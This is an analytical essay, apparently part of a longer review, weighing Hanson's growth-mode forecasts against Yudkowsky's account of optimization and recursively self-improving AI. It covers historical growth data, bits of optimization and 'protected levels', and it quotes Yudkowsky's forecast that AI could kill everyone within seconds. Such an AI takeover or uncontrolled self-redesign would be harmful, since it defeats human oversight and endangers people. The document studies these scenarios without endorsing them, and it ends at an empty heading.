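Roodman nevertheless had a theoretical reason to take accelerating growth seriously, because steady growth is harder to explain. In standard models, if people, capital and technology all depend on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Economists get a constant rate by assuming that something outside the model, usually population or technology, grows at a constant rate. But American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth has fallen from 2.9% to 0.7%.

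He did not expect infinite output. The equation ignores the limits of energy and natural resources. When he added a resource that production uses up, output in his example took off and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

### What the early figures can support

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data could not support most of this. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not yet used, and found that the best of them were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He was confident only that growth had risen in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution,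 and thought that a single jump explained this at least as well as a long acceleration.

This does little to support Hanson's series, because DeLong took his early population figures from the same tradition as Kremer. Hanson's replacements for the oldest figures also have problems. His estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the land area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million, and Weiss, when asked, readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people then than at the start of farming, and the steady forager growth rate would disappear. The estimate for two million BC counts only the breeding population from which people today descend, not everyone alive at the time.

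One commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable. Growth in that period looks faster than in the ten thousand years before it, but a 50% error in the population figure for AD 1 could explain the difference. He thought this should make everyone less certain without favouring separate modes, because growth since 1500, where the records are best, looks like continuous acceleration. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero is enough for growth to reach infinity. Garfinkel suspected that growth within each era was irregular and stayed below some rough maximum. He preferred this to Hanson's model and the other alternatives to a hyperbola.

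Hanson looked to archaeology for support in *Testing My Growth Model*. Many people had claimed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, which would be a transition missing from his list. He wrote that his model implied a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming 5,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. But they fit a continuous acceleration at least as well, and they fit Hanson's curve rather badly, since it puts most of the change to farming within about 2,400 years.

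### Counting transitions instead of fitting a curve

Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, by Ege Erdil, keeps the idea of separate phases without relying on the exact growth rates. Erdil treated the changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry as the only reference class for economic changes this large. He modelled the waiting times between transitions with an exponential distribution, in which a transition is no more likely after a long wait than after a short one. This avoids Hanson's trouble with dates that had already passed, but two cases leave the average wait very uncertain. If the waits do follow this distribution, a 95% interval for the average runs from about a third of the observed value to eight times it. Erdil also warned that the foraging phase might have begun around 200,000 BC, which would make it a tenth as long as Hanson assumed.

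Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objected that calling two events "phase shifts" makes them sound like products of a law when they may have little in common. Erdil replied that assuming the present growth rate will last forever is no safer, and that any forecast of a transition needs some model of how often transitions happen. This is a fair reason to use a rough base rate, but it doesn't show that the next transition will be 150 times faster.

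Erdil's confidence in phases came mostly from general history, in which cities, family size and politics all changed along with output. He thought the world totals look smooth because sudden national changes at different dates add up to a gradual one. Industry reached Britain and the Netherlands first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan. This would explain why Hanson's curve puts the midpoint of industry as late as 2020.

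British records are a good test of this because Britain had nobody to catch up with. In the LessWrong discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, a critic cited estimates that British growth averaged 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% from then until the early 1900s, with rates above 3% later in the twentieth century. An economy growing at 0.6% doubles in a little over a century, whereas Hanson's farming economy takes nine centuries. So Britain was already growing several times faster than Hanson's farming economy before the Industrial Revolution, and it took another two centuries or so to reach modern rates. Erdil had dated the change to between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars. After seeing the figures, he agreed that they favoured a smoother model and wrote that the picture was "less clear than I'd previously thought".

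The same critic proposed settling the matter by fitting both kinds of model to the data up to some date, predicting the next hundred years, then moving forward a century and repeating. He expected the smooth model to predict better, and Erdil thought he might be right. Neither reported running the full comparison.

### Growth since 2000

Growth from 2000 to 2019 provides a shorter test, one that neither side could have fitted in advance. Hanson's preferred curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means between 11% and 12% growth a year. The curve implies that the world economy grew by about 5% in 2000 and grows by nearly 6% in 2026, and it does not reach 10% until about 2200. The table compares the growth that several curves imply for 2000 to 2019 with actual growth.

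| Curve or measure | World product in 2019, as a multiple of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Roodman's hyperbola from data up to 2000 (infinite in 2031) | roughly 5 |
| Hanson's CES curve | 2.7 |
| Hanson's sum of four exponentials | 2.4 |
| World product as Roodman counts it | 2.0 |
| The same, with DeLong's allowance for new goods | 2.3 |

The last row is included because Hanson used DeLong's preferred figures, which include an extra fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. This adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year and accounts for about a factor of two in the 37-fold growth that Hanson reported for the twentieth century. The hyperbola's figure is approximate because it ignores the random shocks in Roodman's model.

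All three curves overshoot, the hyperbola by far the most. Hanson's sum of four exponentials comes very close if we count new goods as DeLong did, and it again beats the CES curve that Hanson preferred. A doubling in 19 years is about 3.7% growth a year. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) used World Bank data to put growth in 2014 at 2.7%, and found the rate settling towards 2.5%. Growth since 2019, including the pandemic slump and rebound, has not come close to 11%. This does not refute the 6.3-year doubling time, which the curve reaches only in the distant future, but the economy has not been moving towards it.

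It is also uncertain whether the industrial economy has a fixed growth rate. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that it grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a roughly constant percentage, as economists usually assume. If we set American productivity in 1947 to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled.

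When both models were fitted to data from 1947 to 1983 and used to predict 1984 to 2019, the constant-percentage model predicted far too much growth, while the constant-amount model was close. Across 23 countries, the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger, and the constant-amount model did better in most of them. American data could not be used to distinguish the two models until the 1960s, partly because the yearly increment had roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950.

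This result fits neither reading of history well. A jump in the 1930s followed by ninety years of equal absolute gains in productivity looks episodic, as Hanson would expect, but the growth rate falls within the episode instead of staying constant. Total output can keep growing exponentially for a while even if productivity doesn't, because capital and population also grow and poorer countries catch up. But the finding removes any reason to think the industrial economy is heading for 11% growth if left to itself.

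Slower progress per researcher is less damaging to the theory behind the hyperbola than it first appears, because an economy can make up for it by having more researchers. In Roodman's illustrative model, growth still explodes unless each doubling of technology cuts the amount a given research budget adds to technology by a factor of more than about 500. American data since 1930 suggest a factor of about eight. But the model assumes that extra output keeps producing extra people, and fertility has been falling since the mid-twentieth century.

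### What a smooth curve would change

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth does come in modes, we should expect slower growth than a hyperbola predicts for as long as the present mode lasts, and then perhaps a jump. On the smooth reading, growth could speed up again without a new kind of economy, because the old feedback stalled when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children, and machines that do human work would restart it.

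Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, develop this argument without relying on prehistoric population figures. They examine whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did, and identify three causes: a workforce that can expand along with output, the speed of that expansion, and the gain from automating many tasks quickly. They also consider objections such as regulation and production bottlenecks. Hanson had already reached a similar number with his own economic model. A reader quotes its results under *Testing My Growth Model* as growth of 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and 45% with it, a doubling every 18 months.

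None of these arguments involves optimization or an AI that redesigns itself. A forecast of explosive growth can come from economics alone, so evidence that growth is about to accelerate sharply would not by itself favour Yudkowsky's account over Hanson's.

A smooth curve would, however, rule out the most distinctive part of Hanson's forecast, that growth speeds up to a doubling every few weeks and then stays there for a while. On a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising until something outside the equation stops it. Even in Hanson's forecast the pause would be brief, because a mode with a two-week doubling time that lasts for eight to sixteen doublings is over in four to eight months. Another 150-fold speed-up would then bring a doubling about every two hours. Roodman noted that if the modes continue, they also lead to infinite output in a finite time. Hanson doubted there was room for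 many more modes, and expected growth to run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

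## Yudkowsky's series: from natural selection to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's history follows designs instead of economic output, and it begins billions of years before human production, where both readings of the economic record start. He first set it out in June 2008 in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post originally titled "Optimization and the Singularity", and added the details that November.

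### Measuring a design in bits

An optimization process hits a small target in a large space, which may contain possible designs, as it does for an engineer inventing a car, or possible futures, as it does for a chess player looking for a win. In *Optimization* (2008) Yudkowsky proposed comparing the number of possible outcomes with the number that rank at least as high as the one the process reached:

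power in bits = log₂ (possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A lock with 40 on-off switches has 2^40 possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion. If exactly one setting opens it, finding that setting takes 40 bits of optimization. If 1,024 settings opened it, finding one of them would take only 30 bits. Someone trying one random setting a second would need about 35,000 years on average to open the 40-bit lock.

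Now suppose that each switch clicks when it is in the right position. The same person can set the switches one at a time and open the lock in under a minute. The result is just as improbable as before, but the search now keeps its partial successes and builds on them. Yudkowsky's history is mostly about how searches became cumulative in this way.

The formula gives both searches 40 bits because it ignores effort. A commenter pointed out that if effort doesn't count, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power of a process by the resources it uses, and he defined intelligence as efficient optimization. By this standard, natural selection is powerful but stupid. It produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed millions of species and vast amounts of time.

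The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes. Hanson noted in a comment that with enough freedom to choose the ranking, any behaviour could count as optimization, though he thought this caused little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that he would assume a ranking only when it helps with prediction. For example, someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. For natural selection, the ranking is how well genes spread. This ranking is only approximate, because gene variant A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

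### Before and after the first replicator

The table arranges Yudkowsky's account by what does the searching, what accumulates and what stays fixed.

| Stage | What does the searching | What accumulates | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | Chance alone | Nothing | The odds of each pattern, more or less |
| First replicator | Copying with errors | Better replicators | The cycle of copying, error and survival |
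| Natural selection | The same cycle, later with sex | Genes | The cycle, apart from rare changes such as cells, DNA and sex |
| Animal brains | Each animal's own learning | Very little | The design of the brain |
| Human brains with language | People building on one another's ideas | Skills and ideas | The design of the brain |
| Writing and science | The same brains with better methods | Records, methods and discoveries | The design of the brain |
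| Self-redesigning AI | The AI | Designs, including its own | Machine code at first, and the laws of physics |

*The First World Takeover* (2008) opens with nine billion years in which nothing much happened. Stars formed and burned, but a star that burned longer or brighter passed nothing on to later stars. The universe was full of whatever formed easily or lasted a long time. A pattern with 40 bits of optimization would turn up about once in a trillion samples. Yudkowsky would not expect to find a 1,000-bit pattern anywhere, because the odds are about one in 10^301.

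A commenter objected that lifeless matter optimizes too, because lightning finds a short path to the ground and rainwater finds a short route to the sea. This is a fair criticism of the claim that optimization began with life. The narrower claim that there was no cumulative search before life still seems right, because one lightning strike does not make the next one better, and the same is true of rivers. Yudkowsky allowed that the odds had shifted a little even before life, since stars made planets more likely and planets made the chemistry of life more likely.

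The first replicator may have been a short strand of RNA, or a ring of chemicals in which each made the next more likely to form. Yudkowsky supposed, for illustration, that it had a one in 10^30 chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. Copying alone would make the pattern ten billion times more common, a gain of about 33 bits. He thought the copying errors mattered far more. Some faulty copies reproduced better than the original, and some of their faulty copies did better still, so this process could reach designs that would almost never form by accident.

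Yudkowsky considered the amount of matter involved unimportant. Any mountain on the early Earth outweighed all the first replicators. He used a thought experiment that swaps tons of those replicators for a few modern cells to argue that "what really matters isn't the production, it's the search".

Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this history, though he thought life had probably begun before the Earth existed. But he and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from it. Yudkowsky called the first replicator a break that no extrapolation of earlier trends could have predicted. One commenter answered that Hanson was in a better position than an observer of the lifeless universe, because he already expected an abrupt change and had a mechanism for it, brain emulation. The origin of life shows that extrapolating a trend can miss a break entirely, but it doesn't help much in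 choosing between two forecasts that both include one.

### How natural selection occasionally changed itself

Yudkowsky distinguished the object level, the things a process improves, from the meta level, the process that improves them. In biology before humans, cats and dinosaurs are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. A cat is immensely more complicated than this cycle, which Yudkowsky found unsurprising because the cycle started by accident and then spent billions of years producing the cat.

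Evolution can speed up without any change to the cycle, because each new adaptation may make others possible. Neurons, for example, may have allowed large moving animals to evolve by letting one side of the body signal to the other. Yudkowsky compared this to jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper makes faster progress without getting any better at jumping.

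Very rarely, an adaptation changes how evolution searches. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky considered several candidates, beginning with cells. A cell boundary forced a group of molecules to reproduce together or not at all, and it kept the products of their chemical work inside. He thought this mainly gave evolution better designs to search, and that it was a matter of taste whether cells also changed the search itself. With DNA, the molecule that stored a design no longer needed to have a useful shape as well. DNA also stored information more accurately, so evolution could maintain longer designs. Sex was his clearest case of a change to the search, because recombining genes from two parents changes how new designs arise.

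Yudkowsky left out some events that biologists treat as milestones. Animals made of specialised cells opened up a huge range of new designs, but evolution went on working much as before. He dismissed the arrival of eukaryotes, the complex cells of plants and animals, with "Meh, so what". A commenter objected that mitochondria, which supply these cells with energy, had made much larger genomes possible and so had sped up and widened the search. While discussing DNA, Yudkowsky admitted that his categories were already breaking down. Anything that opens up enough new designs starts to look like a change to the search itself, so the line between the two levels is partly a matter of judgement.

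He argued that meta-level changes are rare because a change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so. So biologists cannot explain sex just by pointing out that it makes evolution faster. Another commenter replied that faster evolution can bring quick benefits, since offspring that differ from their parents can escape their parents' parasites. Yudkowsky called this explanation plausible. It fits his argument fairly well, because sex would then have spread for its immediate benefit.

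Yudkowsky thought that changes below the meta level could also have large effects. In his account, brains became far more sophisticated between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, although almost no meta-level changes occurred in that time.

### Why human brains were a new kind of optimizer

Animals learn, so their brains do some searching of their own. But compared with evolution, animal brains are not general, because each species can make only a few things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but no bee worked out from scratch how to build a hive, and no beaver could learn to build one. The results of animal learning also don't accumulate, since what a cat learns is lost when it dies.

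Human brains have both properties. People can design an enormous range of things, too quickly for natural selection to contribute significantly. They also pass on skills through language and writing, so later designs can be more complex than earlier ones. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

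In that comparison, the programmer gets credit for a lot of other people's work. A commenter under *Optimization* wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why he wrote about optimization processes and not just optimizers. A nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers.

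*Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of life but have never seen intelligence. The believer predicts that talking hominids will design complex machines within centuries. The sceptic points out that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years and have produced hand axes, while evolution has produced the dividing cell. When the sceptic asks how brains could search so much faster, the believer answers "abstraction". A brain can examine a few designs, infer something about others it has never tried, and skip to a much better one, whereas natural selection has to test each variant in living creatures.

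The sceptic also asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with hominids, would not do 95% as well. The believer replies that ideas will accumulate, rather than improvements to brains, and that a small difference between brains might decide whether a species can take part at all. The believer's boldest prediction is that a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in ten years, which is still far too cautious.

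A commenter objected that the dialogue was a surface analogy, the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had criticised in Hanson. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that if it had proved anything, the debate would have ended there. He wanted to show how absurd the present would once have sounded. Another commenter observed that the dialogue shows that a radical change is possible without showing that one is probable. One could easily write a similar dialogue about a bold prediction that failed.

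### The protected level

Language, writing and science changed how people search, so they belong partly on the meta level. But Yudkowsky thought they had only a shallow effect on the brain. People today have the same main brain structures as the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not automatically start reasoning with it. And nobody can train an arbitrary person to be an Einstein, although a few minor genetic differences apparently made Einstein possible.

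The human brain is therefore a protected level, a part of the improving process that the process's own products do not rewrite. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the same kind of brain makes all of them. The cycle of mutation and selection is the protected level in evolution.

Some readers objected that brains do change, for example when blind people who learn braille use the visual cortex for touch. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the brain's methods of learning, including whatever does the rewiring, and not its individual connections. A commenter under *Life’s Story Continues* pointed out that females choose mates, so brains have long influenced which brains the next generation inherits. This weakens the claim that evolution never feeds back on itself, but choosing among the available mates is a very limited form of design, because no animal has worked out a particular improvement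 to the brain and then made it.

An AI that fully understood its own program could redesign every part of itself that searched for better designs. It would still depend on the laws of physics and, at least at first, on machine code. But Yudkowsky argued that neither of these would do any of the optimizing, whereas a fixed human brain does a great deal of it and makes its own mistakes whatever people teach it.

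Genetic engineering of human brains would also reach the protected level, an obvious counterexample to the claim that only AI could. Yudkowsky accepted that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have enormous effects on society. But he did not count genetic engineering as the same kind of feedback, because people understand little about how genes shape brains and each round would take about 18 years. So his claim is partly about speed and understanding, not only about which systems can change themselves.

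### What determines the speed of a search

In *Life’s Story Continues*, Yudkowsky used three factors to explain why searches speed up or slow down. Slope is how many better designs lie near the current one and how much better they are. Resources are whatever the search uses, such as computing power or the individuals in a population. Efficiency is how much searching the process gets out of those resources, and it depends on how the process works.

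Suppose an adaptation lets a species get more food from the same land, and its population grows from a thousand to a million. Evolution then has a thousand times the resources, but Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that its speed would rise only with the logarithm of the population. He assumed that the benefits of good mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. A simple calculation supports his guess. The best of a thousand random draws from this distribution averages about 7.5 times the mean, and the best of a million about 14.4 times. So if each individual counts as one draw, the best mutation in the larger population is only about twice as good. Once every nearby mutation already appears in each generation, further population growth doesn't help at all.

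*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives a human example, the growth of settled societies after farming began. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people would accumulate ideas a hundred times as fast, especially before they could write. He gave more weight to later developments, including writing and specialisation. Regular trade led to debt records, which led to writing. Surplus food and cities allowed some people to specialise, and he suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. The larger population added resources, and writing and specialisation made better use of them. Each of these inventions also made others easier to develop.

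Yudkowsky called this a cascade, meaning that one improvement leads to a different one. He thought a cascade might also explain how humans moved so far ahead of chimpanzees in a few million years. He guessed that modeling other minds improved self-understanding, which helped language develop, which led to politics, which rewarded cleverness. He argued that selection did not need to become stronger, because steady selection can produce rapid change on a steep slope.

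A cycle repeats the same kind of step. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. With 57 layers in place and the control rod far enough out, each split caused 1.0006 further splits on average, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. He warned that a self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly.

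Yudkowsky used "insight" for knowledge that makes many problems easier, as calculus did. The closest equivalent in evolution is the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins and, when it evolved, could make many more kinds than cells were using.

These ideas explain the past better than they predict the future. With three factors to adjust, one can explain almost any change of speed after it happens, and the slope is hard to know until the search has explored that part of the search space. Yudkowsky acknowledged that predicting which inventions will lead to cascades seems very difficult.

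### Five levels and a loop

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky replaced his two levels with five, though he called the boundaries semi-arbitrary.

| Level | When a person designs a bridge | When an AI designs a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which produced the brain | The programmers, and later perhaps the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The brain's circuits | The AI's basic algorithms |
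| Metaknowledge | Scientific method | Scientific method |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | How gravity works |
| Object level | The bridge | The bridge |

Yudkowsky thought people badly underestimate the cognitive level because they cannot observe it in themselves. They notice what they know but forget how much the brain must do to use it. Early AI researchers had filled programs with statements that looked like knowledge, and in his view this produced almost no intelligence.

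An advanced AI can write a chess program without changing its own basic algorithms. Designing a better way to store and retrieve memories looks like much the same task, but the AI uses such a method itself and can install the new one. It is then working on part of its own mind, so the top and bottom levels have become one.

Hal Finney asked whether "better" means anything definite here, since a new method might store memories well but retrieve them badly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge improvements by how much they helped with other tasks. An AI without that understanding would depend mostly on its programmers to improve it, so his argument applies only once the AI understands a good deal about its own design.

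Yudkowsky expected the self-improvement loop either to stop almost at once or to take off, with little chance of anything in between. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, might speed itself up once by 50% and then find nothing more to improve. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, changed some of its own rules of thumb, used the results to make a few more changes, and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought both were far too weak to keep improving. But if each improvement made further improvements easier to find, progress would soon become much faster than people are used to. He argued from the mathematics of feedback that progress would stay at a steady, human pace only if returns diminished by exactly the right amount.

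Yudkowsky's historical evidence was that roughly constant selection had produced better and better brains without visibly slowing down, and that roughly constant brains had then produced accelerating technology. But both cases had a protected level, an optimizer that its own products did not redesign, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens without one. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he described the comparison as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

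### Why the series contains no growth rates

The series gives no doubling time, no date for the next stage, and no measured curve. Yudkowsky wanted to replace Hanson's graph of products against time with a graph of optimization power going in against optimized products coming out, but he plotted no points on it. He did not estimate how many bits it took to produce a cat or a steam engine, and he accepted that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal problems. He defined a "fast" takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours, but did not calculate this from any past interval.

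He explained this preference in his post on the weak inside view, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. Years earlier he had used Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate when computers would match the brain. He gave this up when he realised that the hardware a mind needs depends on how well its designers understand minds.

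Yudkowsky argued that a numerical forecast needs either parts that can be predicted precisely or a record of similar cases, though he admitted this was partly a justification after the fact. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before its first flight because they can predict each part precisely. Nobody can do this for a self-improving AI, and he had already rejected the outside view, which relies on similar past cases, for anything so new. Even a perfect reasoner might be unable to predict how long the AI would take to improve itself, since the answer could depend on designs that nobody has explored.

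This is a reasonable excuse for not giving a doubling time, but it also limits what the history can support. The history gives some reason to expect progress to speed up when the designer can improve itself. It gives much less reason to expect the change to take weeks rather than years, which was an important part of Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky returned to the same history in his 2013 technical report, this time in more economic terms. He asked how much extra ability each further investment had produced, considering brain size, speed of thought, population and accumulated selection pressure one at a time. He also considered whether what is hard for evolution is hard for engineers.

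In a later exchange about the speed of AI takeoff, Yudkowsky did predict that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, and wrote that "there's never a point with 3000%/year". Growth of 3,000% a year means a doubling every ten or eleven weeks, close to the looser version of Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every few months. Sustained growth of the world economy at that rate would count heavily against Yudkowsky's main expectation.

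## Which past events count as transitions

Hanson and Yudkowsky based their forecasts on largely different events. Of the ten in the table, only the arrival of human culture clearly counts as a transition for both, and they may not have meant quite the same thing by it.

| Event | Counts for | Hanson's reason | Yudkowsky's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replicator | Yudkowsky | Important, but his growth series begins much later | It started natural selection, the first cumulative search |
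| Cells | Yudkowsky, with reservations | No change of growth mode | They opened up better designs, and arguably changed the search too |
| Sex | Yudkowsky | No change of growth mode | It changed how evolution produces new designs |
| Multicellular animals | Neither | His series starts at about this time, but he counts brains, not bodies | Many new designs, but the same kind of search |
| Animal brains | Hanson | The largest brains began to double at a steady rate | What an animal learns is lost when it dies |
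| Human culture | Both | Human numbers grew far faster than brains had | People began to build on one another's ideas |
| Farming | Hanson | World product grew much faster | It mattered mainly for what it led to |
| Writing | Yudkowsky | Few people could write, and it did little for farming | It let ideas accumulate more reliably |
| Science | Yudkowsky | Scientific thinking did little by itself | It improved how people search for ideas |
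| Industry | Hanson | World product grew much faster again | Not among his changes to the search |

Hanson counts an event as a transition if growth became much faster afterwards, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky counts an event if it started a new kind of search or changed how an existing one works, even if no growth rate visibly jumped.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both used the word "meta" for the events they thought most important, which hid some of the difference between their views. In June 2008 Hanson argued that the innovations with the largest effects had been those that changed how fast other innovations accumulated, and he named animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He thought the first farmers and industrialists were not much more capable than their immediate ancestors, but improved faster. Hanson called a change meta if innovation sped up after it, while Yudkowsky called a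 change meta if it altered whatever was doing the innovating. Farming easily meets Hanson's definition but does not obviously meet Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky also thought Hanson had grouped events of very unequal importance. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that Hanson's list was probably the wrong one, because farming "sets too low a standard". He would compare a self-redesigning AI with only one earlier event, the origin of life, and only to judge how big the change might be.

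Hanson replied that whether two things are similar depends on what we want to know about them. A hammer and a mask may have the same colours and texture, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a tool kit. To predict how an AI would develop, he wanted to use economists' concepts for studying innovation and growth. He argued that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were alike in those terms.

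Yudkowsky answered that using the single word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumed the conclusion. Hanson defended his concepts by pointing out that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. But most of that research concerns economies of the last few centuries, so it gives much less support to putting animal brains or the first humans in the same group.

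### Hanson's test of the theory

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's outline of his history on the day it appeared, in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He tried to turn it into a theory that the past could contradict. As he understood it, the speed at which capability grows depends on three kinds of innovation, the most important first:

1. A new dominant optimization process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI that can fully redesign itself.
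2. A change in how such a process works, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among people.
3. An ordinary innovation that makes other innovations easier.

If this ranking is right, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began. The next largest speed-ups, much smaller than those two, should have come with cells, sex, writing and science. Any others should have been smaller still.

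Hanson first compared Yudkowsky's ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like colonies of bacteria (3.5 billion), single-celled eukaryotes (1.8 billion), sexual eukaryotes (1.1 billion) and multicellular animals (0.6 billion). He wrote that perhaps two of the five belonged to the second kind of innovation and none to the first. The beginning of human culture was far less noticeable than any of them. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that it did not strongly support the ranking.

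This part of the test is weak. Natural selection could not have appeared on the list, because it must have begun before there were cells to leave fossils. The list also gives the dates of new kinds of organism, which are a poor guide to how fast evolution was going before and after each one. The gaps between events, a crude measure of speed, are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years, with no clear break at the arrival of sex. Hanson's original post also has a question mark after "Sexual", which the book version drops, so the identification of that event was uncertain.

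Two readers thought Hanson had underestimated how visible humans are in the fossil record. One pointed out that the large animals of North America disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. The other noted that nobody has found pottery or a particle collider in older rock. Both are right about what culture eventually did, but their examples come long after the first humans, and Hanson was writing about when culture first appeared.

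Hanson had better data for the more recent past. His three latest transitions, to humans, farming and industry, had sped up growth by similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require the transition to humans to be much larger than the other two.

The figure for humans compares the growth of human numbers with the growth of animal brains, so we can't use it to tell whether human culture was a bigger change than farming in Yudkowsky's sense.

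Yudkowsky compares the millions of years evolution takes to produce a complex new design with the afternoon a programmer takes. By that comparison, people are more than a billion times faster. But the ratio includes the effects of farming, writing, science and industry, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human culture either.

### What caused farming and industry

Hanson also thought the theory committed Yudkowsky to particular answers in long-running disputes about what caused each transition. Yudkowsky would have to attribute the first humans to culture passed down the generations, farming to writing, and industry to scientific thinking. Hanson said he knew too little about the first humans to comment, but he rejected the other two explanations.

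Hanson argued that few early farmers could write, and that what they wrote did not help them farm. He found it more plausible that farming led to writing. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place instead of constantly moving.

The dates support him on writing. People in the Near East were growing crops by about 9000 BC, more than 5,000 years before anyone in Mesopotamia could write. In Hanson's own fitted curve, most of the shift from forager to farmer growth happens between about 6000 and 3700 BC, also before writing. People in New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without writing.

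His own explanation of farming is plausible but probably incomplete. People began farming independently in several parts of the world within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so a warmer and steadier climate may have mattered as well as accumulated skill. The two explanations are compatible, because people may have needed both the knowledge to farm and a climate that made farming worthwhile.

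For industry, Hanson argued that scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places but were not particularly useful by themselves. As in his growth paper, he guessed that the key was networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records a similar view eight years later, when he said that the main cause of the Industrial Revolution was new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies. He did not think any single invention, such as the steam engine, had caused it.

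British history gives him some support. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, but on the estimates that Erdil's critic cited, British growth did not pick up until about 1781. If scientific thinking had been enough, we might have expected growth to pick up sooner. The delay of about a century is easier to explain if knowledge first had to spread among people who could use it, but we would also expect a delay if industry depended on something else.

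Energy is an obvious candidate. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter that places AI in the history of life, describes the Industrial Revolution as a partnership between people and heat engines, with coal doing more and more of the work. The chapter includes a plot by Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) of wages against population in England. Before the eighteenth century, wages fell when population rose, and rose after plague reduced it. Later, the two could rise together. The plot is good evidence that an old limit on the economy disappeared, but it doesn't show whether coal, better communication or something else removed it, and economic historians still disagree about the cause.

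If Hanson is right that networks of experts explain the rise of industry, industry fits Yudkowsky's theory better than Hanson's criticism suggests. A network in which specialists can build on one another's results changes how people search for ideas, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a meta-level change. Hanson did correct Yudkowsky, who had described science mainly as a set of instructions for thinking, but the networks are also a change in how people search. If the explanation is coal and steam engines, industry would be harder for Yudkowsky to accommodate, because these are object-level innovations and industry sped up growth about as much as farming had.

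### Yudkowsky's replies

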